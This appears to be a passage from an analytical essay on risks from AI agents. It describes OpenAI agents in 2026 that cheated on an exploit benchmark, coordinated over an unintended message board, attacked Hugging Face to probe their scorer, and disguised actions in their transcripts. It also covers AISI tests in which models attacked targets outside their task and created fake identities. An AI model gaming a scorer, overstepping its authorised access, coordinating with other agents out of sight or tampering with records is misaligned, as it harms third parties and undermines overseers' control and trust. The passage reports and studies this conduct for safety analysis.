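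The choice of tasks matters even more. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between the training reward and what people wanted. Where there is a mismatch, they worry that consistent errors would dominate as models become more capable, because other errors would shrink. They therefore recommend more research on models that learn to exploit a badly chosen reward.

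Scaffolds can also change the balance between bias and variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. A scaffold that has copies of a model vote could make the remaining failures more consistent. Combining answers in this way is rarely practical for actions that can't be undone.

### The Hugging Face incident

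In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI failed in much the same way at the same time by attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

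OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to show that it can exploit a particular software weakness. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model". Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, the agents given these tasks discovered that they could exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

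The agents with impossible tasks all aimed for a passing score. They soon found a way to produce the required proof without doing the task, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check. METR thinks the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the scorer worked.

The aim therefore came partly from the assignment and partly from the models. OpenAI had given the agents a task they could pass or fail, but it had asked them to exploit one piece of software. METR found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. The models themselves treated passing as more important than the task. They may have learned this in training that rewarded passing scores, though the incident alone can't establish that. This is goal-directed risk in a limited sense, since the agents planned towards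 something OpenAI did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that a model has a lasting aim it would bring to every task.

To get information for the group, some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. This might suggest an aim beyond their own scores, but some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer, so they had little to lose.

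In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. These views are compatible, because if an ordinary task can lead agents to attack another company, people have reason to worry even if the models have no goals that outlast the task.

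No programmer had written code to coordinate the agents, because they weren't supposed to meet. One agent did much of the coordinating. It reasoned that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything", and it sent out hundreds of assignments. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen runs had received work that originated with this agent. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. In effect, they built their own scaffold out of messages, with the kind of division of labour that BabyAGI's code had supplied in 2023. This is strong evidence that models can apply their planning to a project that nobody assigned.

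The surrounding software let a very large number of agents run in parallel for days and leave messages through a shared service. Better isolation would have prevented the cooperation, however well the models planned.

The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those that OpenAI started, and many had impossible tasks, so the incident doesn't show how agents usually behave. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either, because in about 7% of those that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, always on a small scale. Supervising agents by reading their plans therefore requires keeping the agents from tampering with the record.

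### GPT-6 Astra in simulations

In a July exercise run by the UK's AISI, agents had to break into three simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, and AISI gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. The agents sometimes acted outside the simulation. Of the 19 known events, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". As in the Hugging Face incident, the testers supplied the goal and the access, but the models chose to use that access in a forbidden way to pursue the goal.

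OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a great improvement. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, which show that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that these results are limited because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

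AISI's September simulations were less reassuring. AISI tested an early version of Astra without the separate programs that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3%. Socket reports that Astra also created fake identities in such tests.

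The tests differed, so both sets of results could be correct. A model might respect a clearly marked boundary in one setting and ignore a less obvious one in another. Also, AISI's figures are for completed attacks, which require ability as well as willingness. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all, the results would be close to AISI's. Astra would then be no more inclined than Sol to leave its task, but far more likely to do damage when it did.
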